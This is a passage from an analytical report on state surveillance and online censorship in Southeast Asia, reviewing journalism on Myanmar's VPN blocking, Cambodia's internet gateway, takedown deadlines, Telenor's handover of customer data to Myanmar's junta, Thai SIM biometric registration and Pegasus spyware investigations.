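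The rest of the law contains much of what critics feared in 2021. Authorities can demand user data with a written request, without court approval. Appeals against penalties on a platform go to a ministry and then to a government committee. A new offence, distributing material "not suitable to be viewed by the public", carries up to six months in prison, and the law doesn't define what is unsuitable. The law probably changed very little about shutdowns. Its suspension powers cover platforms and content but don't mention mobile networks, which the junta had already been cutting for four years.

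Human Rights Myanmar guesses that the junta softened the VPN ban either because businesses complained or because the military had acquired Chinese equipment good enough to block VPNs by itself. Its later study gives the second guess some support. In the months before the elections of December 2025 and January 2026, the share of network tests that found Proton VPN blocked rose from 82 to 93 per cent, and the share that found Facebook blocked rose from 72 to 98 per cent. Human Rights Myanmar describes such figures as shares of the public's attempts to reach a site, but they come from 198,000 technical measurements and don't measure how many people gave up. In 98 per cent of cases the block looked like an ordinary fault, such as a page that would not load.

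### Cambodia's gateway

Cambodia planned to control the internet through a national gateway. Hun Sen's decree of February 2021 gave every internet provider a year to connect to it. The gateway's operators would block or disconnect connections on grounds that included security, national revenue, morality and custom. Companies that refused to connect risked losing their licences and having their bank accounts frozen.

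Chandran's story of 16 February 2022 came out on the day the system was supposed to start. The evening before, a telecommunications ministry spokesman had announced a delay, blaming the pandemic and giving no new date. She opened with Sovann Chhay, the teenager jailed over Telegram comments that the authorities considered insulting to officials. He was 16 when police arrested him, and his father, a member of an opposition party, was already in prison. His mother, Prum Chantha, worried that he didn't understand the danger and told Chandran, "I can't watch over him all the time like the government can."

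His case is better evidence about Cambodia's courts than about the gateway, since police arrested him and at least 34 others in 2021 without it, and Chandran doesn't report how they found his messages. Critics expected the gateway to make such arrests more common. Naly Pilorge of the rights organisation LICADHO said there would be no oversight to prevent arbitrary censorship, and Chak Sopheap, of the Cambodian Center for Human Rights, feared that the government would use the gateway against dissent before the elections of 2022 and 2023. Alejandro Gonzalez-Davidson, founder of the environmental group Mother Nature Cambodia, said that the more effort activists put into protecting their communications, the less they have left for opposing the government.

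A government spokesman did not respond to Chandran. Officials had previously said that the gateway was essential for "peace and security" and that the decree neither authorised the collection of user data nor restricted free expression. The claim about user data is hard to reconcile with the decree, which requires gateway operators to retain and share personal data, according to Human Rights Watch. The decree also makes providers register users under their real identities. Whether it restricts free expression would depend on how officials used a power to disconnect anything that offends "tradition and customs", and they have not yet had the chance to use it.

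The gateway was still delayed on 1 December 2023, according to Internet Society's *Cambodia's National Internet Gateway* (2023). *Internet Impact Brief*, a summary on a Stanford University site, also describes the start date as unspecified and the decree as still in force. It is unclear whether Cambodia has built any of the gateway since then. Chandran's headline, which said that the gateway "raises fears", was accurate, but parts of the article describe what it "will" do with a confidence that events in the following years have not supported.

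### Deadlines for removing posts

Other governments in the region require social media companies to do more of the work of controlling the internet. Chandran's two surveys, from July 2021 and December 2022, show that these rules became more specific.

In the first, Indonesia had told digital services to register with the government and give it access to their systems and data, or face being blocked. Officials said they wanted a fair playing field, while Lakhdhir called the regulation "a tool for censorship". Thailand had just banned "false messages" that caused panic or confusion, and let its telecoms regulator order providers to cut off the internet addresses responsible. Six Thai media associations saw this as an attack on free expression while the public was criticising the government's handling of the pandemic. Vietnam appeared only briefly, among countries with new rules against false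 news about the coronavirus. Singapore planned to let police use data from its contact-tracing app in some serious criminal cases, and critics worried that other uses would follow.

By the end of 2022 all four countries had set deadlines for platforms, as Context reported:

- **Indonesia:** four hours for urgent cases and 24 hours for the rest, covering unlawful content and anything that "disturbs public order". Companies that fail to comply face fines, criminal charges or a block.
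- **Vietnam:** 24 hours for "false" content, with a possible ban for platforms that miss the deadline.
- **Thailand:** as little as 24 hours, without a court order.
- **Singapore:** "within hours" for harmful content, after which the authorities can ask internet providers to block it.

The governments had a reasonable argument for speed. Vietnam's information minister, Nguyen Manh Hung, told parliament that false news spreads very widely if officials deal with it slowly, and that is surely true of some posts. But a company with four hours, or even a day, has little time to find out whether a post is false or whether the order is lawful. If the penalty for leaving the post up is a ban and there is no penalty for deleting it, the company will usually delete it. Access Now and ARTICLE 19 made this objection to the Thai rules.

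How well the deadlines work for a government depends on how much the company wants to stay in the country. Indonesia had about 176 million Facebook users, and Damar Juniarto of SafeNet said the platforms would have to weigh the new rules against their interest in large and growing markets. Myanmar's junta had much less leverage. Facebook banned the military from its platforms in February 2021, after the military had blocked Facebook. This difference in leverage may partly explain why Access Now recorded 95 shutdowns in Myanmar in 2025, compared with two in Indonesia and one in Vietnam, though Myanmar is also at war. Access Now similarly says that China's thorough censorship gives the authorities less need to cut off internet access.

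A country can have few internet shutdowns and still punish online speech severely. Bui Van Thuan, a former teacher in northern Vietnam, criticised a plan to have soldiers deliver groceries during a Covid-19 lockdown in 2021. Police arrested him days later, and in November 2022 a court sentenced him to eight years in prison for propaganda against the state. Officials said he had posted more than 100 articles on two Facebook accounts, over two dozen of them "against the state". His wife, Trinh Thi Nhung, said officials had never proved that the account they cited was his.

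## Surveillance through phones: network interception, SIM registration and spyware

To punish someone for a post, officials first have to connect the account to that person. Bui Van Thuan's wife said they had never done this in his case. Phones make it easier because people carry them everywhere and often register them in their own names. Governments get information from phones mainly through network operators, SIM card registration, and spyware on the phone itself.

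A network operator has to know roughly where a phone is to connect a call, and it keeps logs of who called whom and when. The authorities can ask for these records afterwards. They can also demand intercept equipment in the network, which lets them listen to calls and read messages in real time. Telenor (2025) described both kinds of access in answers to Norway's OECD contact point, which hears complaints about multinational companies. Encrypted apps hide the content of messages from the operator, but not the phone's location.

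SIM registration gives the authorities much less information. It tells them who owns each SIM card, the chip that gives a phone its number, but nothing about what the owner says. Without registration, the operator's logs identify callers only by number.

Spyware runs on the phone, so it can copy nearly everything on it, including photos, emails and messages that encryption protects as they cross the network.

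### Phone checks and intercept technology in Myanmar

Chandran's January 2022 story, as printed in BusinessWorld, begins with a form of surveillance that needs no technology. Security forces at a checkpoint in Yangon told a group of young men to hand over their phones, questioned them about their social media apps and fined one for using a VPN. Chandran gives no source for the scene, though Fortify Rights had told her about similar checks.

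People turned off the location setting on their phones, used encrypted apps and bought foreign SIM cards to avoid surveillance. A foreign SIM keeps a person's name out of Myanmar's registers. Turning off the location setting only stops apps from learning where the phone is, and the mobile operator still knows. None of these precautions helps much at a checkpoint, where just having the wrong app can get someone into trouble.

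The story's most serious finding, that telecoms and internet companies were secretly ordered to install intercept technology, comes from Reuters. The companies received the orders months before the coup, while the elected government was still in office, so Chima's point about inherited surveillance applies here too.

Activists told Chandran they expected the junta to put more pressure on the companies. It already had influence over two of the four mobile operators, because the state backed MPT and the military backed Mytel. One of the other two was Telenor, which is majority-owned by the Norwegian state.

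### Telenor's sale

Telenor announced in July 2021 that it would sell its Myanmar business to M1 Group, a Lebanese firm. It later said that the junta kept pressing it to activate surveillance technology, and that it was leaving to avoid breaching European Union sanctions. Activists asked it to stop or delay the sale because the buyer would get the call records of about 18 million users. By January 2022, Reuters reported that the junta wanted M1 to take a local partner with military links.

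Access Now wanted Telenor to explain who would receive the data and how it would limit the harm. In February 2022 Telenor published a statement, *We cannot make our employees in Myanmar delete data*. The company said the law required operators to store traffic data and that employees who broke the law or disobeyed the military could be in danger.

The sale went through on 25 March 2022. The local partner, Shwe Byain Phyu, now holds most of the company, now called ATOM, according to SOMO's *Telenor faces legal action over human rights abuses in Myanmar*. SOMO, a Dutch research group that supports former customers in their case against Telenor, says the sale also included surveillance technology that Telenor had installed and tested. Telenor maintains that it never activated its interception technology, according to ScandAsia's *Telenor rejects key criticism in OECD review of Myanmar exit*.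 Both statements can be true, because a company can install and test equipment without letting the authorities use it.

### What Telenor had already handed over

Chandran's January 2022 story was mainly about what might happen to customers' data after the sale. But Telenor had been giving customers' data to the junta since the coup. Myanmar Now reported this from industry sources shortly before the sale closed, and the Norwegian broadcaster NRK published details from documents in August 2025. About 1,300 customers had their data handed over or their phones blocked, according to TRT World's summary of NRK's findings, *Norwegian telecom company shared personal data with military junta in Myanmar* (2025). Nearly 500 customers were at risk of arrest, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's summary.

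The junta asked for names, addresses, identity numbers, call logs and last known locations. An operator holds all of these in the normal course of business, so the junta did not need intercept technology to get them. Hasselgård and Nordahl (2026) wrote for NRK that Telenor has since admitted it never refused a request.

In April 2026 a Swedish non-profit, the Justice and Accountability Initiative, sued Telenor in Norway on behalf of customers whose data the company had shared. SOMO's *Myanmar customers sue Telenor for sharing private data with military* reports that the claimants know of at least 1,253 phone numbers and want about 9,000 euros for each customer. B.T.'s *Domstol åbner for søgsmål mod Telenor i sag om data til militærstyre* (2026) explains that the case includes everyone affected unless they opt out. The 1,253 figure therefore doesn't show how many people chose to sue, although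 news reports often describe it that way.

Two of the claims are about particular people:

- **Zeya Thaw** was a rapper and member of parliament. The military asked for his call logs on 31 October 2021, and Telenor's staff in Myanmar handed them over despite an internal assessment that this would probably lead to his arrest. Soldiers arrested him on 18 November. A closed court sentenced him to death, and his widow, Tha Zin, learned from a newspaper in July 2022 that the junta had hanged him.
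- **Aung Thu**, an activist, was already in jail when the military asked for his data on 22 September 2021. The authorities had withdrawn a sedition case against him, but police re-arrested him at the prison gate on 17 October, and a court gave him five years under terrorism laws. He came out in 2025.

The order of events doesn't prove that the data caused either outcome. The military was already looking for Zeya Thaw and may have had other ways to find him. It didn't need to find Aung Thu, so his claim depends on how the court used his records. SOMO says only that the military "likely" relied on them, and Aung Thu says he saw no evidence at his trial.

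This matters most for the money the two claimants say they lost, because they intend to prove that the disclosures directly caused the loss. The smaller sum claimed for every customer is for distress and anxiety, and does not depend on an arrest. The internal assessment in Zeya Thaw's case is powerful evidence because, if the claimants describe it accurately, it shows that people at Telenor Myanmar foresaw the danger and went ahead.

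It is less clear how far up the company such decisions went. In October 2025 the claimants' lawyer, Jan Magne Langseth, said there was evidence that the decision "went all the way to the top". SOMO, writing about the suit six months later, described requests that Telenor's risk assessment team in Norway had reviewed and recommended granting, but said the claimants don't know whether any went higher than that team.

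### Telenor's defence

Telenor says that Myanmar's law required it to provide the data and that it had no real choice. It told news agencies that its employees risked "imprisonment, torture or the death penalty" if the company disobeyed.

This defence is serious because the staff lived among soldiers who had shot protesters, and managers in Norway would have been risking other people's safety. But Telenor never refused a request, so it is not known how the junta would have responded to a refusal. The OECD contact point blamed the military above all and accepted that Telenor had faced hard dilemmas, but still concluded that the company had fallen short of the OECD's guidelines. Telenor replied that an employer cannot give instructions that put its employees' lives at direct risk.

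Norwegian police raided Telenor's headquarters on 15 September 2026. They have charged the company with complicity in crimes against humanity for repeatedly giving customers' traffic data to the regime between the coup and the sale, according to Røst's *Telenor siktet for mulig medvirkning til forbrytelse mot menneskeheten* (2026). In Norway, a charge of this kind makes a company a formal suspect and comes before any indictment. SOMO's Joseph Wilde-Ramsing told Røst that prosecutors would not have brought the charge unless they were completely sure of their evidence. That claim is too strong, and he acknowledged that he had not seen the evidence. Telenor told Reuters that no individual is under investigation (*Norway police investigate Telenor over suspected crimes against humanity in Myanmar*, The Straits Times, 2026).

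A second charge alleges that the sale included surveillance equipment covered by sanctions and that Telenor had no permission from Norway's foreign ministry to transfer it. The danger to staff in Myanmar is a weaker defence against this charge, since Telenor could presumably have applied to the ministry without putting them at risk.

Two days after the raid, a district court ruled that the class action could go ahead. Telenor appealed in October, arguing that the case does not meet the legal conditions for a group claim. The police were still investigating in late November, when Ye Lin Myint, who leads the group behind the suit, told Flamman that attempts at a settlement had failed (*Telenor lämnade Myanmar*). A committee of Norway's parliament opened its own inquiry in December 2025, after the government declined to show it what ministers and the company had discussed, according to Digi.no's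 *Fakta om Telenors virksomhet i Myanmar*.

### SIM cards in Thailand's south

Myanmar's junta asked for data on chosen people, while Thailand's government required it from everyone with a phone, but only in the far south. Most people there are Malay Muslims, and separatists have fought the state for decades. Thai authorities announced in 2019 that residents of Yala, Pattani and Narathiwat, and of some districts of neighbouring Songkhla, had to re-register their SIM cards with fingerprints and a facial image, Chandran reported in December 2021.

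The registration deadline was 30 April 2020, according to New Mandala's *The Patani Panopticon*, which mentions face scans but not fingerprints. The country was in lockdown by then. The three mobile companies sent text messages, then cut off customers who had not registered. Rights groups said many of them were elderly people or villagers who couldn't get to a city in time, while others refused because they didn't trust the government with the data.

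Chandran writes that "thousands" lost their service. Pornpen Khongkachonkiet's estimate is far higher, at about a third of the region's SIM cards, but it includes cards that were only at risk of being cut off, so it doesn't show how many people lost service.

Wannawawee Waeyoh, the teacher in Chandran's story, asked why the authorities needed biometrics as well as his identity card. They said that insurgents used mobile phones to set off bombs, and that biometrics would stop them from using stolen identities or unregistered cards. A face scan could plausibly help with stolen identities, because it can show that the person registering a SIM card isn't the person on the identity card. Chandran doesn't report whether SIM cards bought elsewhere in Thailand still worked in the south. If they did, a bomber could easily have avoided the rule by using one of those.

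### Did the order reduce attacks?

Ronnasil Poosara, the police commander who credited the order with reducing phone-triggered attacks, also told Chandran that tracking suspects had become "more effective". The story includes no figures on the attacks.

Testing the claim would require monthly counts of attacks for several years before and after the order, broken down by type of trigger. The total number of bombings matters more than the number triggered by phone, which could fall without making anyone safer if attackers switched to timers or radios.

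The timing is an even bigger problem, because the order took effect as lockdowns began and attacks might have fallen anyway. Researchers also can't easily compare the south with somewhere similar, because the rule covered the whole conflict area at once. The best evidence would probably be police records showing which SIM cards investigators recovered from bombs, how their owners had registered them, and how often a face or fingerprint led to a suspect whom investigators would have missed with the identity card alone.

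People in the south have a particular reason to ask for such evidence. From 2007 security forces there used a bomb detector called the GT200 to search houses and arrested more than 400 young Malay Muslim men. The science ministry tested the device only in 2010 and found it detected explosives 20 per cent of the time. An activist in Songkhla, who used the pseudonym Abdullah, told New Mandala that he would never register his SIM because the face scans reminded him of the GT200.

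### Cameras and DNA

Chandran also reports that the southern provinces were the first to get more than 8,000 AI-enabled cameras connected to a central system, but other accounts are less definite. New Mandala describes a January 2020 announcement that the government would add AI to at least 8,200 surveillance cameras, and a 2022 investigation by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, still called the system "planned". A military spokesperson told Chandran that facial recognition was an essential part of the military's monitoring, so it was probably in use somewhere, but not necessarily on all 8,000 cameras. New Mandala found it unclear whether the cameras would use the facial images collected for SIM registration. If they did, registration would be far more intrusive.

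Security forces had been collecting DNA in the south since 2012 for a databank meant to help them identify insurgents. In 2019 the army began collecting DNA during annual conscription, but only in the three provinces and four Malay Muslim districts of Songkhla. Between January and September 2019, Pornpen's organisation, the Cross Cultural Foundation, documented about 140 cases of security forces coercing people into giving samples. The authorities denied collecting DNA without consent.

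The Foundation sued over the SIM order on behalf of a Pattani resident, and the court had not ruled when Chandran's story appeared. The case could have made the telecoms regulator justify requiring biometrics in only one region.

Pornpen was under closer surveillance than the story could have reported. Citizen Lab's *GeckoSpy* reports that someone infected her phone with Pegasus on or around 16 November 2021, a few weeks before the story came out.

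### How investigators found Pegasus

Apple began warning iPhone users on 23 November 2021 that state-backed attackers had targeted them. Several Thai activists who received the warning contacted Citizen Lab, which investigated with iLaw and DigitalReach. The researchers first checked the phones of people Apple had warned, then asked confirmed victims to suggest others who might be at risk.

Pegasus leaves traces in an iPhone's logs, and the researchers compared these with samples of its code and other evidence from six years of earlier cases. They confirmed that the phones of at least 30 people were infected between October 2020 and November 2021. The attackers sent malicious files that the iPhone's software opened automatically, so the victims didn't have to click on anything.

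Citizen Lab keeps some of its indicators secret so that spyware operators can't learn to avoid them, so outsiders can't fully repeat its tests. It therefore gave data from five of the phones to Amnesty International's Security Lab without revealing its own results, and Amnesty found Pegasus on all five. This blind check is good protection against bias, which is especially important because Yingcheep and another iLaw staff member were among the victims.

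The number of victims is probably higher than 30, because the investigators could test only iPhones and looked mainly among people who knew one another. The 30 known victims were only some of the targets, and their cases can't be used to estimate how common the spyware was in Thailand.

### Who operated it?

Forensic evidence can show that a phone was infected with Pegasus, but Citizen Lab says this evidence alone does not point strongly to any one customer of the spyware's maker, NSO Group. NSO says it sells only to "vetted and legitimate" government clients, for use against terrorists and serious criminals. If so, a government was responsible for the infection.

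The circumstantial case against the Thai state is strong. All the known victims were people it had reason to watch, and many infections came just before protests. The operators also seemed to have private information. Niraphorn Onnkhaow was not a protest leader, but hers was one of the names on a student group's bank account for donations, and the attackers infected her phone 14 times. A foreign government would have found it harder to learn about her role, and would have risked a scandal by hacking so many prominent Thais. Citizen Lab had found signs of a Pegasus operator in Thailand as early as May 2014, and in 2018 it identified one whose targets were all in the country.

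None of this identifies an agency, which is a problem in court, where someone has to be held responsible for the hacking. Yingcheep told Context in February 2023 that this made it "a difficult case".

In July 2022, after the investigators published their findings, a minister told parliament that Thailand used surveillance software in cases involving national security or drugs. He denied it days later. Even his original statement was of limited use to the victims, because he had not named Pegasus or said that anyone had used it on activists.

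### The lawsuits

In November 2022, iLaw sued NSO in Bangkok's Civil Court for eight of the victims. The court dismissed the suit, ruling that their cases could not be combined. Yingcheep then planned to sue the company in his own name and to bring a separate case against the government in the Administrative Court. Golda Benjamin of Access Now thought the chances of success were slim but that even a small victory would justify trying. Thailand's data protection law was little help because it largely exempts government agencies.

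Jatupat Boonpattararaksa, a protest leader, later brought his own case against NSO. The Civil Court dismissed it in November 2024, ruling that he had not sufficiently proved that Pegasus had infected his phone. His was one of the five phones that Amnesty had checked independently, so the court evidently required more evidence than the agreement of two laboratories.

NSO did worse in the United States, where a federal judge in California found it liable in December 2024 for sending Pegasus through WhatsApp's servers to about 1,400 phones in 2019. A jury awarded WhatsApp about $167 million in punitive damages in May 2025. In October 2025 the judge cut that to about $4 million and barred NSO from targeting the app. The ruling doesn't cover the Thai infections, which came through Apple's software. But WhatsApp won without having to prove which government had ordered each attack, which is what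 the Thai victims have found hardest to prove.
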